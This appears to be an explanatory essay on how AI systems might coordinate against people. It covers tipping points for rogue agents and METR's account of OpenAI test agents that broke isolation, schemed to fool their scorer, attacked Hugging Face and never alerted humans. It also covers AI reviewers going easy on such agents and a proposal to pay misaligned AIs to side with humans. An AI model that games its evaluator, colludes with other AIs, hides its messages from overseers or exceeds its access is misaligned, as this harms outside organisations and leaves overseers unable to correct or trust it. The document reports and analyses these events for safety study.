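The tipping points are small partly because each agent sees so little of the group. Suppose every agent in a large group uses whichever of two names most of its last three partners used. The tipping point is then one-ninth, or about 11%. If 10% of the group is committed to the new name, the share using it rises to about 17% and stalls, but with 12% committed, the name spreads slowly at first and then to everyone. The tipping point would be about 17% if agents went by their last five partners, and 50%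 if they could see what the whole group was doing. A few committed agents can therefore tip a group whose members judge by a handful of encounters, much as a few officers with a radio station can mislead an army. AI systems that shared a reliable count of who had joined would be harder to tip this way.

The game also gives agents no reason to prefer one side. Both names earn the same reward, and choosing the losing one doesn't lead to prison, as it can in a coup. With the game's payoffs, an agent that could see everyone's choices would switch once half the group had. If the new option also carried a penalty of 60, perhaps because people might shut down any AI that chose it, the agent would wait until 70% had switched. Training that made an AI unwilling to harm people could raise the figure further. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, and the experiments used models that are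 now old or small. Their most useful finding is that the share of rogue agents needed to move the rest varies, so no single percentage, such as the 25% from human experiments, will apply to every group.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in the test and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

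METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They weren't trying to take power, and they seem to have been interested in Hugging Face only as a possible source of information.

The messages moved gradually from requests for help to ways of cheating, and then to an attack on an outside company. This resembles the stepping stones in *Indirect tipping*, except that METR found no group that had planned the final step from the start. A few agents did become coordinators and assigned work to the others.

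The agents also made sacrifices for each other. Some ran experiments to get results the others could use, even though this was likely to ruin their own tests. When one agent hesitated to keep a promise to do this, another pressed it to go ahead, and it seems to have agreed. METR noticed no free-riding, whereas the volunteer's dilemma suggests that governments would free-ride. But some of the volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little left to lose.

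### Contagion or a common cause

On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Officers joining a successful coup would produce a similar curve, as would a crowd who all heard at once that a shop was giving away free food.

METR used AI to sort the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't check the results closely.

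| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Answers, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

Almost all of the agents wanted something that would have been just as useful if nobody else had joined, which points to a common cause. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model. They had the same kind of task and the same mistaken belief about how the scorer would judge them. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that in some cases the agents' training had included working with other agents.

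But the message board did more than let each agent act on its own wishes. Participation began to climb after one agent posted a discovery and another confirmed it, and a quarter of the joiners in METR's sample were following assignments. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but carried on because its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Most likely, the agents were already disposed to join, and they learned of the opportunity and organised through the board. In Granovetter's terms, most would have had very low thresholds. METR couldn't test this by giving fresh copies of the main model the same news with different numbers of agents already taking part, because OpenAI had locked the model away.

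A few agents behaved differently. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email a stranger for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected on ethical grounds. But none alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that had considered it. Some treated the board as the authority to report to. This is worrying if people rely on AI systems to report each other, even though the agents had no plan against people.

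METR had a milder version of the same problem. It had too many records to read, so it used agents to analyse them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that they were lying, but couldn't rule it out. An AI may be too lenient when it supervises other AIs, even if it intends no harm.

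Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few separate escapes and found large teams instead. She felt this was more than halfway from the cheating that AI agents had done six months earlier to a full takeover. She thinks a takeover would begin with agents gaining control of the AI company. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication and concealment useful. If so, they might stop cooperating as soon as their tasks conflicted. In July nearly all of them were trying to fool the same scorer, so the breach is weak evidence about how AIs with opposed aims would treat each other. It is even weaker evidence about AIs from different companies, because both models belonged to OpenAI.

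### Paying AIs to side with people

If AIs might unite, people could try to give some of them a reason not to. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes two kinds of reward, though its author says it argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement. An AI that admitted to wanting a takeover would get a reward at once, much like the bargain Kokotajlo described, but nothing that could help it seize power. An AI that could have helped a takeover but stayed on the human side would get a much larger reward later, once people were safe, very rich and able to check what it had done.

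Suppose a payment from humans is worth *C* to the AI and a takeover by AIs is worth *T*. Let *h* be the chance that humans win even if it turns against them, and let *d* be how much its turning would raise the chance of a takeover. It should side with humans if

*hC* > *d*(*T* − *C*)

The left side is the payment it would lose by turning against people who then won anyway. The right side is what it would gain in the cases where its own choice decided the outcome. If other AIs would pay it *A* after a takeover for having helped, (1 − *h*)*A* also goes on the right side.

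Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to an AI, the payment humans offer it is worth 20, and humans have a 60% chance of winning without its help. The next table shows how confident the AI must be that people will actually pay before it would help them, assuming no other AI makes it an offer.

| How much it could raise the chance of a takeover | Trust in humans needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8% |
| 5 points | 38% |
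| 10 points | 71% |
| 20 points | No amount is enough |

A payment can thus win over an AI with little influence even if that AI mostly doubts the promise, while the AIs with the most influence are the hardest to win over. People could offer them more, but a larger promise may be harder to believe. Another AI could also make a counter-offer. If the AI in the second row trusted both sides completely, the rival AI would have to offer it more than 20.

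The proposal also includes giving each generation of AIs different starting aims, so that an early AI would gain less from a later one's takeover. Developers could still try to give every generation human aims in the end. It is unclear whether they could vary the starting aims easily.

Rewarding a model for confessing during training wouldn't work, because it would teach every model to confess, whatever its aims. The reward has to be something the AI already wants.

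### Whether an AI would believe the offer

The colonel faced the same obstacle with the generals, but here humans are the side that might not keep its promise. Once people had won, they would no longer need the AI's help, and many voters would dislike rewarding a system that had admitted it was dangerous. The people who made the promise might also have lost power by then. No court would enforce the promise, because AI systems have no legal right to sue.

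The proposal gives some reasons to hope that people would keep the promise. A reward that is huge by today's standards would cost a very rich civilisation almost nothing, and many of those who made the promise would probably still be alive. The proposal recommends putting the promise in writing, setting money aside, and paying early cases promptly so that later AIs could see a record. Early payments would be the most useful, because they would be evidence of how people behaved after getting what they wanted. A company that announced such a scheme and then quietly deleted the first AI to come forward would have done worse than one that had said nothing.

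Some safety measures make it harder to convince an AI that an offer of amnesty is real. Carlsmith suggests making real chances to escape or defect difficult to tell apart from traps, so that scheming takes extra reasoning and an AI that schemes does worse in training. An AI used to such traps would have good reason to suspect that the offer was another one. It also learns about the world largely through text that its developer chooses, so the developer could have invented the fund and the record of payments. Developers could promise never to fake that particular offer in a test and let outsiders run the fund, but an AI would still have to trust the developers that the outsiders existed.
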